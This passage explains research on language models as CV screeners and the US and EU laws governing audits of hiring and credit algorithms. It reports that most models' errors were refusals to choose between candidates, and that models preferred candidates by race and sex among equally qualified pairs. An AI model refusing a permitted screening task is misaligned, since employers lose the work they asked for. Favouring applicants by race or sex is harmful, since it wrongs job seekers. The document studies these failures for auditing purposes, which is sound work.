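*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 matched pairs of Black and white applicants and measured the gap in selection rates between the two groups. Differences in qualifications can't explain a gap between matched applicants, so it is much more informative than a gap between real applicants. But it doesn't show whether the models select good candidates.

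To measure that, an auditor needs to know which candidate is better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) started with 186 real job descriptions. For each, language models wrote a CV that met the requirements, then made a second version by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones, so the better candidate was known in advance. Other pairs had equal qualifications but different wording, and the correct answer was to choose neither. Names, awards or memberships indicated each candidate's race (Black or white) and gender.

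The nine models tested varied widely in how often they chose the better-qualified candidate. When candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs, and GPT-4o mini did so in 50% to 59%. When candidates differed by three, the rates were 99% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 86% to 97% for GPT-4o mini. For most models, the great majority of errors were refusals to choose rather than choices of the weaker candidate.

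Castleman and colleagues found that the better candidate was passed over at similar rates across races and sexes. This error is close to a false negative, so a recall audit based on these pairs would have shown little sign of bias.

In the equal pairs, by contrast, when awards or memberships revealed race and sex, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases and candidates from the other three groups in an average of 24%. When the models could not abstain, they chose white men least often overall, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference and the pattern weakened or reversed for one job. Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for the bias against minority groups that earlier studies had found.

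The contrast resembles the problem of infra-marginality. When one candidate is clearly better qualified, that difference can outweigh a small preference for one group, so the preference is hard to detect from error rates on such pairs. It shows when candidates are similarly qualified, as many applicants for a competitive job are likely to be.

The CVs were mostly synthetic, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. On anonymized real CVs, the rate of correct choices fell by an average of 9 points. The labels record only whether a CV lists more of the job description's qualifications, not whether the person would do the job well.

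### What the law asks for

Most of the relevant laws don't set a maximum gap in recall or precision. Regulators were revising several of them in 2025 and 2026, so employers and lenders need to check whether the proposals described here have taken effect.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before its use, and must publish a summary. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio or require auditors to report error rates.

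Under the city's rules, the auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give its size and selection rate. This percentage cutoff is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure. An auditor could exclude a group of 1,900 in an audit of 100,000 applicants, but not a group of 10 in an audit of 500.

Bommasani and colleagues also point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers and that its worked example appears to merge all positions, which could hide disparities like those in the pymetrics records. They cite research showing that employers have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

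Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which covers practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. Workers can still sue under Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, because Congress expressly included this kind of liability in it in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* cites a Reuters report of June 2026 that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face a California lawsuit over alleged bias in its screening tools.

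The legal position in credit is less secure. The Upstart monitor assumed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits unjustified disparate impact, as the official commentary on the act's regulations then indicated. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing those regulations to say that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims. That change would remove much of the federal legal pressure on consumer lenders to look for less discriminatory models. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute that covers mortgages, does allow disparate-impact claims.

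California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's ban on employment discrimination, including disparate impact, to automated decision systems. Employers must keep related records for four years. A court or agency can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the testing was, and what the employer did about the results, but the rules don't specify which metric to use.

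The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment and for judging individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must examine their data for possible biases and, where appropriate, tell users how well the system performs for particular groups. These duties come closer to requiring error rates by group than a rule requiring impact ratios does, but the act sets no maximum acceptable gap. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these systems.
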